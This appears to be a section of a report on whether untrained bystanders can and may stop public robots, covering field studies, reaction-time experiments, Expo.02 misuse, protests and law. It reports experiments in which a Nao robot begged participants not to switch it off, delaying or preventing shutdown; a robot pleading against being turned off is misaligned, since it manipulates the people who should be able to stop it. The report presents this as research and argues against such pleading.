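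Operators object that splitting the authority does nothing to prevent false stops and may make each one more expensive. Someone who presses the button by mistake cannot restart the robot, so it waits for the operator. A prankster can stop it again as soon as the operator restarts it. People in genuine distress can also cause repeated stops. In May 2011 a crowded train broke down near Kentish Town in London, and its passengers took almost three hours to reach the station. They repeatedly set off the alarms, which hampered the driver's efforts to get them there.

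Better design can reduce this burden. Under the British specification, once the driver has acknowledged one alarm, the system acknowledges any others until the crew have reset them all. A robot company could likewise treat several presses as one event, and let a remote operator clear a pause within a minute or so. It would then need to send someone only after an emergency stop. Reserving the restart for the operator also limits what a stranger gains from stopping the machine, since they still can't steer it, unlock it or redirect its parcel.

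These measures don't help much against someone who presses the emergency stop for fun every day, so a robot in a busy nightlife district may need different arrangements from one in a hospital.

A company could also let people cancel their own presses within a few seconds. The British specification does not let passengers do this, presumably because anyone could then silence a genuine alarm, including the person who caused it. A short grace period would be reasonable for a delivery robot's help button, since a person whose call someone else cancelled could still press the emergency stop. The emergency stop should have no grace period, because a second stranger could cancel the stop and restart the robot while the first was still in its way.

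## Can people who have never seen a machine stop it in time?

A stop button protects people only if someone presses it, however carefully its designers have decided who may restart the machine. To use it, a stranger has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, find the control and operate it before the harm is done. Researchers have studied most of these steps, but usually one at a time, and often with people who knew what to expect.

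### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how passers-by would respond to a robot that appeared to be stuck. They built a white box on wheels about the size of a delivery robot, put an "on delivery" sign on it and secretly drove it by remote control at three places on a university campus in Sydney. Each time, it stopped at a puddle full of leaves, as if its cameras could not interpret the reflections. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read about the problem and tell the robot whether to go on.

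In 15.5 hours, passers-by helped 29 times, 12 times alone and 17 in groups. Most people walked past without noticing the robot. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that roughly 13,000 people went by, or about 450 for each time somebody helped. The ratio is rough because the estimates come from 15 minutes of video per location and the robot was not stuck the whole time.

The team tried to attract more attention with a waving flagpole, then added a two-note beep. The flag made little difference. The beep made more people glance at the robot, but it did not lead to significantly more help.

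Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who saw the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, three were in a hurry, and nine understood that it was in difficulty but left it alone anyway. Two people took the waving flag for a greeting, and three thought the beep was meant to get their attention or stop them bumping into the robot.

The Sydney figures probably understate how many people would notice a dangerous machine, because a robot waiting at a puddle is easier to ignore than an arm sweeping plates off a table. They are a better guide to failures that are easy to miss, such as a robot that blocks a wheelchair user's way or rolls slowly towards someone with their back to it.

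Clearer signals would help in some of these cases. Yu and colleagues cite another study in which a robot asked passers-by aloud for directions, and 36 of about 100 gave them. But a robot can only ask for help with a problem it has detected, and the one at Haidilao may not have detected any.

People do step in when the trouble is obvious. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) describes field observations in which passers-by cleared snow in front of delivery robots or gave them a gentle push. People can see that a robot is stuck in snow without a flag or a beep, and the remedy is the same as for a car. The observations don't show how common helping is, because they leave out the people who walked past. Someone happy to push a robot free might also hesitate to stop one, because the owner wants it freed but may not want it stopped.

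Even people who are watching a robot can be slow to notice a wrong movement. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, asked nine students and industrial workers to monitor a robot while doing another task, and measured how far it moved before they responded to an unexpected motion. The robot moved further when the other task was more demanding, when the motion began at the edge of their view, and when the light was only 10 lux, about as bright as a lit street at night. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) warns that technicians absorbed in their work may not notice an unexpected movement at all. A pedestrian looking at a phone at dusk has all of these disadvantages and isn't monitoring the robot.

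### Deciding to act

Of the nine people in Sydney who understood the problem and still walked on, five said the robot was someone else's property. One thought it "would just be rude to touch it", and two worried about breaking it. Three others felt unqualified. Some passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge and often left without doing anything more.

The same worries would apply to a stop button on the robot's body. Yu and colleagues conclude that a robot has to signal clearly that bystanders may interact with it. For a stop button, the simplest signal would be a sign saying that anyone may press it in an emergency. The sign would go next to the button because ISO 13850 advises against putting text on the button itself.

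Fear of blame can also delay someone who has seen the danger. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, describe the choice using signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence. A person sees a movement that could come from a dangerous machine or a safe one. They should press if the movement is sufficiently more likely to come from the dangerous one. Leaving out any reward for being right, the theory sets the threshold at:

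threshold = (1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false stop / cost of a missed danger)

Suppose *p*, the share of such movements that are dangerous, is 1 in 100. If someone thinks a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is about 0.1, and they should press on a slight suspicion. If they expect a bill for damaging an expensive robot, they may think a missed danger is only 10 times as bad. The threshold then rises to about 10, so they should press only if a dangerous machine is at least ten times as likely as a safe one to move that way.

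Helander and colleagues were concerned that workers under pressure to keep a production line moving may wait too long to stop a robot because restarting it is costly. They also note that people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. A bystander who ought to stop the machine at the first sign of trouble will therefore probably wait for more evidence. A company could lower the threshold by promising not to charge anyone for an honest mistake.

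Some people hesitate because they feel sorry for the robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

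Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who tried to switch it off waited an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Two said they were afraid of doing something wrong, which is closer to what the passers-by in Sydney said.

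*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) reports a similar result with a firmer instruction. The experimenters told 106 students in advance to switch Nao off at the end of a task. When the students were about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. 35 of them (33%) left it on, compared with 30% in the earlier experiment, where switching off was optional. There was no comparison group with a silent robot, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the plea, but a third of the students probably wouldn't have ignored a direct instruction for no reason.

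Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others, published in 2007, in which no participant refused and all switched the robot off. They hesitated almost three times as long if it had behaved intelligently and agreeably during a game. According to IEEE Spectrum, they had just heard over an intercom that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever, which may help explain the hesitation.

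Nobody was in danger in any of these experiments. A parent whose child is under a robot's arm is unlikely to hesitate because the robot says it is afraid of the dark. Manufacturers can also avoid most of this problem by not making robots plead. A restaurant robot that jokes with customers should stop joking as soon as someone reaches for the stop control.

The feelings that a robot's movements produce are harder to avoid. In Oberlender and Erel (2025), *It was Tragic*, 40 students sorted screws while an industrial arm moved as if it were following their work, and then pressed a button to turn the arm off. In one group, the motors all lost power at once, and most participants said the arm had "died". In the other, the arm slowly folded inwards before the motors lost power, and most said it "went to sleep".

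The participants had already pressed the button when they saw this, so it cannot have discouraged them, but it might make someone more reluctant next time, especially if they already feared breaking the robot. The sudden shutdown resembles a category 0 stop, and the slower one resembles category 1. The possible reluctance is a small reason to prefer category 1 where both are equally safe, but it does not justify making an emergency stop slower.

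People may also assume that a machine knows what it is doing. Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), using a guide robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the mock emergency, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They may have trusted the researchers more than the robot, since few people expect a university to expose them to a real fire. But diners could similarly trust a restaurant not to let a dangerous robot near their table, which would fit the reports of customers at Haidilao laughing and filming.

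Other people's calm can be just as misleading. In an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when they sat with two people working for the experimenters who ignored it.

There may have been a similar effect in the Sydney study. On the busiest path, where about 28 people passed each minute, there was one intervention for roughly every 930 passers-by, compared with about one for every 200 at the two quieter sites. People helped about as often per hour at the busy site as at the others, so the much larger crowd did not get the robot moving any sooner. People may have been waiting for someone else to act, but they may also have been hurrying to or from public transport, or unable to see a knee-high robot in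 the crowd. The robot's signals also varied between sites.

Other people's presence can help bystanders act once somebody has started. Yu and colleagues saw one group discuss the robot, hesitate and turn to leave, then come back and look through the lenses with a second group that had just arrived. A bystander who shouts "stop that thing" may therefore help even if somebody else is closer to the button.

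### Finding the control

The evidence is thinnest on whether people can find the stop control on an unfamiliar robot. None of these experiments put people next to one and timed their search.

Horstmann and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they had shown every participant the Nao robot's on/off button beforehand, along with a few other functions. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, only 36 succeeded on the first attempt, while 27 needed two or three attempts and eight needed four to seven. Eleven needed help from the experimenter, and one person had completely forgotten how to do it.

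The button was probably part of the problem. A single press made Nao give a status report, and shutting it down required holding the button. Someone who heard the robot start talking could reasonably conclude that they had pressed the wrong button. ISO 13850 avoids this by requiring that a single action trigger an emergency stop. Nao's button was an ordinary power switch, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would cope with a large red emergency stop button. It is more relevant to home devices, many of which also need a long press to turn off.

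Many people know red buttons from escalators or machines at work. They also know roughly where to look on an escalator, but on a robot the button may be on the back, as on Rainbow Robotics' legged robot, or on a remote control, as on AgiBot's X2. Someone facing a swinging arm could be hit while walking round it to look for a button. The accidental presses at Expo.02 show that visitors could reach the robots' buttons, but not how many people could find one in a hurry.

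### Pressing it before the machine arrives

In the 1980s, engineers began measuring how quickly people can stop a robot, because technicians had to work close to moving arms while programming them. The worry was that even a slow arm could crush a technician against a fixed object. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* tested nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30, none of whom had a job programming or maintaining robots. A General Electric P-50 industrial arm sometimes moved past the point where the volunteers expected it to stop. The experiment measured how much further it travelled before they pressed a button, and how often they failed to respond.

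Helander and colleagues measured this overrun in a similar pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. The participants watched an arm make between 20 and 30 identical movements, three of which went too far. Before they stopped it, the arm overran by an average of 6 cm when moving at 15 cm per second and 10.9 cm at 45 cm per second. Tripling the speed did not triple the distance because a fast wrong movement is easier to see, so people responded in about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.4.

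These men knew that the arm would misbehave and which button to press, and they had practised twice, so their times are close to the best a person could manage. In an earlier Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues cite, participants pressed a control to raise a robot and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but the safety calculation allowed 1.42 seconds to cover slower responses.

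Helander and colleagues divide the total time into three parts: perceiving the movement, deciding what to do and moving the hand to the button. They estimate the last part with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

movement time = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

*D* is the distance from the hand to the button, *S* is the size of the button, and *I* is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With *I* at 0.1 seconds and a button 4 cm wide, a hand 10 cm away needs about 0.16 seconds, and a hand 60 cm away needs about 0.4 seconds. So reaching across a table for a button takes about a quarter of a second longer than reaching for one 10 cm away, as long as the person already knows where it is. The model has no term for search time, since a factory worker shouldn't need to search.

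*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) confirms that the hand movement takes little time. Twelve men with no experience of programming or maintaining industrial robots held a control unit and watched a P-50 robot arm for errors. After 20 practice stops each, they took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average to move a hand to the button, depending on its size and position. They were about 7% quicker to press a button one inch across than one half an inch across. That hundredth of a second is trivial for a bystander, who would benefit from a larger button mainly because it is easier to see.

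A delay that is harmless beside a slow factory arm can be far too long beside a delivery robot. The table shows how far each would move before anyone pressed the button, excluding braking distance. The arm's speed of 25 cm per second is the limit an American standard set for slow operation in the 1980s.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Arm at 25 cm/s | Delivery robot at 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
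| 0.3 seconds | Forewarned men in the pilot by Helander and colleagues | 8 cm | 0.5 m |
| 1.4 seconds | Allowance for slower responses in the Japanese experiment | 35 cm | 2.3 m |
| 4.7 seconds | Average wait before trying to switch off a Nao that did not plead | 1.2 m | 7.8 m |

A frightened stranger might react faster than the people with Nao, who had no reason to rush. But those people already knew where the button was. A stranger who has to notice the danger, overcome some embarrassment and find the control could easily take several seconds.

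That is too slow to prevent a single blow from an arm or a collision with a robot two metres away, so the machine's own sensors have to prevent those. A bystander's stop is more useful when the harm goes on for longer, as it did at Haidilao. It could also help someone whose clothing is caught, or stop a robot that is slowly pushing a pram towards the kerb. Supporters of open access have a strong argument in cases like these.

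### What defibrillators show about devices for strangers

The best-studied emergency device made for untrained people is the automated external defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped beating effectively. Spoken instructions tell the user where to stick two electrode pads, and the device then checks whether the heart rhythm needs a shock.

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students in Aachen at the start of their first year. Each student had a manikin and a training defibrillator that delivered no current. The researchers told them only that the patient was unconscious, was not breathing and had no circulation, and that the device might help.

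Of the 236 participants, 226 delivered a shock with the defibrillator without any instruction in using it. They took 81 seconds on average, and the slowest took almost three minutes. About 86% put the pads in the right place, and 94% kept clear of the manikin during the shock. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture that did not cover that particular device, the average time fell to 57 seconds.

These students were young and had chosen to study medicine, and 28 of them had some earlier medical training. Those 28 took 73 seconds in the first test, compared with 83 for the others, so the result does not depend on the students with training. A sample of older people might well have been slower.

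Children can also use defibrillators. Beckers and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison of sixth-grade children with trained professionals in which every child put the pads in the required area, but they note that the participants had received some instruction first. *The Effects of an Intervention Based on the Flipped Classroom* tested children aged 10 to 13 after training. All of those taught by the new method delivered an effective shock, as did 92% of the comparison group. Both studies suggest that children can follow the steps, but neither tested children who had never heard of the device.

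This is encouraging for stopping robots, because using a defibrillator is much harder than pressing a stop button. The students had to open the lid, pull a handle, attach two pads to a body and, with one version of the device, press a button at the right moment. If 96% of them could do that without instruction, most people should be able to press a red button once they are standing in front of it.

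But the students did not have to notice that someone had collapsed or search a building for the device. They also knew they were supposed to act, so they did not have to worry about touching somebody else's property. The trial is strong evidence that strangers can operate a well-designed emergency device, but it provides almost no evidence that they would get as far as trying.

The 81 seconds include about 20 seconds for the defibrillator to analyse the heart rhythm and charge, as well as the time taken to attach the pads. A stop button needs neither, so it would be wrong to conclude that a stranger would take over a minute to stop a robot. It would also be wrong to assume the quarter of a second from the factory experiments.

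Differences between devices can matter more than differences between users. In a comparison cited by Beckers and colleagues, 24 people with almost no training each tried three defibrillators. They put the pads in the wrong place about 4% of the time with one model, 21% with another and 42% with the third. A robot company therefore can't assume that untrained bystanders can use its stop control just because they can use another company's.

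Extra buttons are a particular risk. In the second test in Aachen, three students using the fully automatic model failed to deliver a shock. The model needed no button press, but its spoken prompts confused them, and they turned it off while trying to press a shock button. A stranger faced with several buttons on a robot could make the same kind of mistake. The safest arrangement is for every button within a bystander's reach to stop the machine, so that pressing the wrong one does no harm.

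## Misuse of open controls and the legal right to interfere

Strangers who can stop a robot in an emergency can also stop it by mistake, for fun or in protest. Operators fear this would happen often enough to ruin the service. The largest early test of that fear took place in Switzerland in 2002, when robots with stop buttons spent five months among the public.

### Eleven guide robots with red buttons

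Eleven robots called RoboX gave guided tours of the robotics pavilion at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition. Each was 1.65 metres tall, weighed 115 kg and had a prominent red emergency button. Over 159 days they ran for 13,313 hours and interacted with about 686,000 visitors, most of whom had never dealt with a robot before.

*Robox at Expo.02* (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003) reports that visitors "very frequently tested" the robot's stop button. Pressing it halted the robot at once and sounded an alarm, and *Robots Meet Humans* (Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues, 2005) notes that this made the button a favourite with some people.

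Other presses were honest mistakes. The robot asked visitors to choose a language by colour, starting with "red for French". Some immediately pressed the red emergency button instead of waiting for the language button that lit up red. The team rewrote the introduction several times. A designer could avoid the problem by making no other button red.

None of the papers on the exhibition gives a count of emergency button presses. Jensen and colleagues estimate that staff had to intervene about 25 times a day across the whole exhibition. *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, by Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, reports 4,086 critical failures, meaning ones that stopped a robot until somebody stepped in. That is about 26 a day, so the two figures almost certainly cover the same events. Of those failures, 3,216 came from the computer that handled speech and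 other interaction, which had unstable software. Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues left the emergency button out of these statistics, noting that visitors could release it as well as press it. The 25 daily interventions therefore mostly reflect software trouble rather than misuse, and visitors may have pressed the button far more often than that, or less.

Because visitors could release the button themselves, a false stop probably disrupted the exhibition very little. It would be more disruptive under the middle view, where only the operator may restart the machine.

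People also interfered with the robots without using the button, by kicking them, pushing them around and standing in their way. Blocking became a popular game because the robots were slow and stopped on contact. Blocked robots complained, but visitors became more persistent when the team made the complaints more varied. On 504 occasions a robot lost track of its position, mainly because visitors or untrained staff had moved it by hand without disconnecting its motors. Siegwart and colleagues thought that staff did this more often than visitors, to clear jams, and that visitors copied them.

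Jensen and colleagues saw no accidents and received no safety complaints. Collisions did happen, but visitors usually provoked them. The robots never went faster than 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace, so an abrupt stop was unlikely to hurt anyone.

A bystander would have been right to press the button during at least one fault. When the pavilion overheated, laser scanners failed and the navigation software kept using the last scan it had received, so the robot drove on until it hit something. The safety system had no check for this until the team added one. The papers don't mention whether a visitor stopped a robot in that state.

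Expo.02 is good evidence that strangers will often press an open button for reasons unrelated to danger, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so on an ordinary street. Visitors came to play with robots and typically stayed for 10 to 30 minutes, so the novelty had no time to wear off. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in a school where pupils' enormous interest in a robot vanished within a week. People could also press the button more often on a street, because the pavilion had staff who could tell them to stop, while a delivery robot usually travels alone.

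### Children who block robots

Children can be especially persistent. In 2015 the roboticist Dražen Brščić and colleagues described how children in a Japanese shopping mall blocked a humanoid robot, insulted it and sometimes kicked or hit it. The researchers programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were nearby and whether they were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for somebody tall, who was likely to be a parent.

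Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues later interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had mistreated a robot in a mall. Many had been curious about how the robot would react, or had enjoyed mistreating it. About half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing, so making a robot seem more sensitive is unlikely to protect it.

The children's curiosity and the popularity of the alarm at Expo.02 both suggest that people press such controls partly to see the reaction. A stop button should therefore respond as dully as possible, because a siren, a flashing face or a hurt-sounding remark would encourage a second press. A steady light and one short tone are enough to show the person who pressed it that it worked.

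### How much would false stops cost?

Fire alarms are a useful comparison because almost anyone in a public building can set one off. In recent years, roughly four in ten incidents attended by fire services in England have been false alarms, according to Home Office statistics. Most of these come from equipment, such as a smoke detector reacting to burnt toast. Only about 3% of false alarms are malicious, and that includes hoax phone calls as well as people pressing alarm points for fun.

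The figures are encouraging, but they don't show how likely a passer-by is to misuse an alarm point, which is what a robot company would need to know. A stranger who stops a robot on an empty pavement also has less to fear than someone who sets off a fire alarm, who risks prosecution and may have to face angry colleagues or classmates. Records of train and escalator stops may overcount misuse, since staff may log a justified stop as misuse, as happened on the German train.

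The cost of false stops depends at least as much on how long they take to clear as on how many there are. A rough estimate of the working time a robot would lose is:

share of time lost = *n* × *p* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of people who deal with the robot per hour, *p* is the share of them who stop it without good reason, and *t* is the time in hours before it moves again. The robots at Expo.02 averaged 51 visitors per hour. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 visitors made a false stop, a robot would have one about every 20 hours. If a remote operator can clear the stop in a minute, the robot loses less than 0.1% of its working time. If an employee has to travel for half an hour to reach it, the loss is about 2.5%, or 15 minutes in a ten-hour day, plus the employee's wages.

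A company could probably tolerate either figure. But if one person in 50 pressed the button, the robot would stop about once an hour, and sending an employee each time would be unworkable. Supporters of operator control are right that an open button could become too expensive in some places. Nobody can say how common such places are until companies publish counts of false stops.

### Stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone

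In July 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. A car would wait with its hazard lights flashing until someone removed the cone. The group objected, among other things, to robotaxis that had blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The campaign came shortly before California's regulator voted in August to let both companies expand their paid services.

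Waymo called the tactic vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. The protesters could reply that a cone does no damage and anyone can lift it off. But the cone might strand a passenger, and a stopped car can block the same buses the protesters wanted to protect.

The protest was about whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, so no improvement to a single car's behaviour would have prevented it. The protesters exploited the car's caution about unfamiliar objects, not an emergency stop that the companies had provided for the public. A company cannot remove that caution without making the car more dangerous.

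### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, for standing in front of a delivery robot. Avride runs the robots, which began carrying Uber Eats orders in the city in March. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that Marvin saw one as she left a flu-shot appointment and stood in its path. Officers arrived after what she called "quite a long time" and asked her to let the robot complete its delivery, but she repeatedly refused.

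The police had received a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot", according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026), but they issued Marvin a violation notice for disorderly conduct. She said she would contest it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly. News reports had given no outcome by early November.

Marvin's main complaint is that the robots take work from human couriers. Blanton (2026), in *Was a Philadelphia woman arrested for blocking a delivery robot?*, reports that Marvin is also concerned about hazards on the pavement and the robots' cameras, and that she usually holds a robot up for 10 to 15 minutes. So safety was one of her objections to delivery robots in general, but she was not trying to stop this one from hitting anybody.

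She also took care to leave room for pedestrians. "I wasn't impeding any persons. I was impeding a machine," she said. KEYT's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026) quotes her saying, with a laugh, that she thought she had "more rights than the robot did". She surely does, but the legal question is how far a protester may obstruct the customer who had paid for the food and the company using the pavement to deliver it, not what rights the robot has. The question would be much the same if the food had been on an unattended trolley.

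Blanton notes that Pennsylvania gives delivery robots the status of pedestrians but requires them to yield to people. Anyone can therefore interrupt a robot briefly by stepping into its path, but this doesn't mean they may keep it there. Similarly, a driver must stop for someone on a pedestrian crossing, but that person may not stand there for fifteen minutes in protest against cars.

### Stopping a robot to prevent an injury

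Someone who steps in front of a robot because it is about to hit a child is in a much stronger legal position than Marvin. Pennsylvania's disorderly conduct statute applies only to someone who intends to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessly risks causing it. One form of the offence is creating a hazardous condition by an act that "serves no legitimate purpose", and protecting a child is plainly a legitimate purpose. The rescuer would also have no reason to keep blocking the robot once the child was safe, whereas Marvin stayed after the police told her to move.

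If prosecutors brought a charge anyway, the rescuer could rely on necessity, which Pennsylvania law calls justification. It excuses conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. In *Commonwealth v. Capitolo* (1985), the state's Supreme Court refused this defence to protesters who had trespassed at a nuclear power station. The court required a clear and imminent harm, a reasonable expectation that the act would avert it, no effective legal alternative, and no decision by the legislature to rule the defence out.

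A robot rolling towards a toddler's back easily meets the first three conditions. The loss of couriers' jobs, however serious, does not, because it isn't imminent in the required sense and blocking one delivery won't prevent it. A general belief that delivery robots are dangerous would probably fail for the same reasons.

Mistaken interventions are the difficult cases. A stranger who stops a robot that was only backing up to make room for a wheelchair causes a delay but doesn't intend to annoy anyone, so a conviction for disorderly conduct seems unlikely. A court would be less forgiving if the stranger had kicked the robot over when warning the person in its path would have been enough.

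Self-defence is an awkward legal argument for interfering with a robot. In Pennsylvania it covers force against another person who is using unlawful force, and a robot is not a person, even if the traffic code counts it as a pedestrian. Writing about self-defence against robots and drones in 2015, the law professor Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo thought it obvious that people may usually use force to protect themselves if a robot physically attacks them. They found it harder to say what people may do about a robot that only seems threatening, for instance because it might be spying on them.

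### Who pays if the robot breaks?

A person who damages property in an emergency can avoid a criminal conviction and still have to pay for the damage. German law is unusually clear about when they must pay. Section 228 of the Civil Code allows someone to damage another person's property to avert an imminent danger that the property itself is causing, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. They owe nothing unless they caused the danger themselves. Under section 904, damaging property that was not the source of the danger may also be lawful, but its owner can claim compensation. A bystander who breaks a robot's arm to free a trapped hand would therefore not have to pay for the arm, but might have to pay for a café chair they broke in the process.

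American courts reach a similar result less directly. People who damage property out of necessity generally have to pay for it, unless the owner's wrongdoing caused the danger. A bystander might therefore have to show that the robot's owner or operator was at fault, which is hard for a passer-by to do. Pausing a robot for a minute without harming it carries less legal risk, because a company suing over interference with its property would normally have to show damage or the loss of its use for a substantial time.

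Few people standing next to a misbehaving robot will know any of this. In Sydney, passers-by left a stuck robot alone because it was someone else's property or they were afraid of breaking it. News of an arrest for standing in front of a robot could make others more hesitant, even though Marvin's reasons were different from theirs.

### How a marked button changes the law

California makes it an offence to tamper wilfully with a vehicle without the owner's consent. That could cover putting a cone on a robotaxi, and perhaps reaching for a switch under its bodywork. But if the company had fitted an outside button with a sign telling people to press it in an emergency, it could hardly claim that someone who did so lacked its consent. A marked button therefore gives bystanders permission in advance, so they don't have to hope that a court will later accept a defence of necessity.

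The legal right to interfere can have limits. Britain's railway byelaws forbid passengers to interfere with trains and escalators, except by using marked emergency equipment in an emergency. A law on public robots could similarly protect anyone who stops a robot in the honest belief that it is about to cause harm, even if they are wrong, and penalise people who stop robots for amusement or to steal from them. Honest belief is a generous test, and some pranksters would lie to meet it. A stricter test would catch a few more of them but would also punish untrained bystanders who misread an unfamiliar machine.

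Protest needs separate treatment. Pressing a stop button is a poor way to settle whether robots should replace couriers, and a legislature could reasonably exclude protest from the protection. But this exclusion would not decide whether Marvin has a constitutional right to stand on the pavement.

### Would removing the button prevent abuse?

People in Philadelphia already abuse delivery robots without using a button. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) describes videos of residents kicking the robots, sitting on them and covering them in graffiti. Roughly a dozen robots operate at any time, and they are easy to catch and block because they are just under 3 feet tall and travel at up to 5 miles per hour. The videos drew comparisons with hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that couldn't move by itself and that vandals destroyed in the same city in 2015. Avride and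 its partners have decided to expand the service despite the abuse.

Leaving out the button would still prevent some misuse. Someone who blocks a robot has to stay there to keep it from driving off, whereas someone who presses an emergency stop can walk away and leave it stranded. A group of teenagers could disable five robots in an evening with buttons but would struggle to stand in front of all five. A button also lets someone stop a robot discreetly, which might help a thief but was of no use to Marvin, who wanted to talk to passers-by.

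| Way of stopping the machine | Does it work if the sensors fail? | Does the machine stay stopped when the person leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in front of a delivery robot | No, unless it stops on contact | No |
| Putting a cone on a robotaxi | Not reliably | Yes, until someone removes the cone |
| Pressing an independent emergency stop | Yes | Yes, until someone resets it |

The most important safety difference between blocking a robot and pressing its stop button is that blocking works only if the robot detects the person and stops. A robot working well enough to do this is also less likely to need stopping. At Expo.02, a robot with an overheated scanner would have driven into anyone who tried to block it, and only its bumpers or the button could have stopped it. Blocking is also useless against a swinging arm, and it is a lot to ask of someone who uses a wheelchair or is holding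 a baby.

Removing the button would therefore take away the stop that works when detection fails, and pranksters and protesters could still delay most robots for as long as they stood in the way. The case for removing it is strongest where people repeatedly strand robots that are too light and slow to do much harm. Even there, a company should first try clearing false stops remotely and removing any alarm that people find entertaining.

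## When stopping creates a new danger

A stop button helps only if the machine is safe to be near once it has stopped. A slow wheeled robot usually is. After pressing a guide robot's stop button at Expo.02, a visitor only had to walk around a heavy, stationary object. But stopping a walking robot can make it fall, and stopping a car can cause a collision.

### Why a wheeled robot can simply stop

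A machine stays upright without help as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by the points where it touches the ground. A delivery robot has a wheel near each corner, so its polygon is nearly as long and wide as the robot, and cutting the power doesn't change that. Prather and Keller call such robots statically stable.

Makers of warehouse robots rely on stopping being safe. Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics told Tech Briefs that these robots monitor their distance from people and stop when someone gets too close. A bystander's stop button would therefore only make the robot do something it already does routinely. The robot might stop in an awkward place, such as across a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, but somebody can then move it.

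### Walking robots need power to stay upright

A humanoid robot's motors have to keep making small corrections to hold its centre of mass, which is roughly at waist height, above a support polygon little bigger than its feet. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to the motors can cause a fall more dangerous than the original reason for stopping. Prather and Keller describe a machine of over 60 kg slumping or tumbling to the ground and trapping anyone or anything underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people.

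A robot can still fall after its joints lock, just as a rigid shop mannequin falls over if someone bumps into it. A robot that locks in mid-step, or while leaning over a table, may already be past the point of balance. Prather and Keller conclude that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

Locked joints can also make the fall worse. If a robot tips over like a rigid pole, the speed at which its head hits the floor is roughly:

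speed = √(3 × *g* × *h*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and *h* is the robot's height. Current humanoids are 1.63 metres tall on average, according to Prather and Keller, which gives a speed of about 25 km/h. The formula assumes that the robot's weight is evenly spread and its feet don't slip. A robot whose joints give way gradually would crumple and land more softly.

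The person who presses the stop button may be the one in most danger. As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a safety zone around a humanoid robot, with a radius equal to the robot's height and adjusted for its speed and direction, because the robot could topple anywhere within it. Someone pressing a button on the robot's body is at most an arm's length away, easily close enough for it to fall on them.

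### A four-legged robot with two emergency stops

Rainbow Robotics' RBQ robot has two emergency controls. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the red button on the robot's rear stiffens the legs by putting every joint into "High Damping". Damping resists fast movement more strongly than slow movement, like the closer on a heavy door, so the robot sinks slowly instead of dropping. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors and, according to the manual, is only for critical situations.

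This division suits bystanders because a passer-by can reach only the rear button, which triggers the gentler stop, while the harsher one requires the app. But the gentle stop works partly because a four-legged robot can sink down between its feet. A humanoid with damped joints would fall more slowly, but it could still topple forwards as its knees gave way.

Even the RBQ doesn't become safe immediately. Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow up to about a metre for it to stop on flat ground, and more on a slope. The legs don't lock when the power goes off, so the robot can slide or roll on stairs or a slippery floor. Users should check the floor and the robot's posture, then approach only from a safe direction. A stranger won't have read these instructions and may walk straight up to a robot that is about to slide down a ramp.

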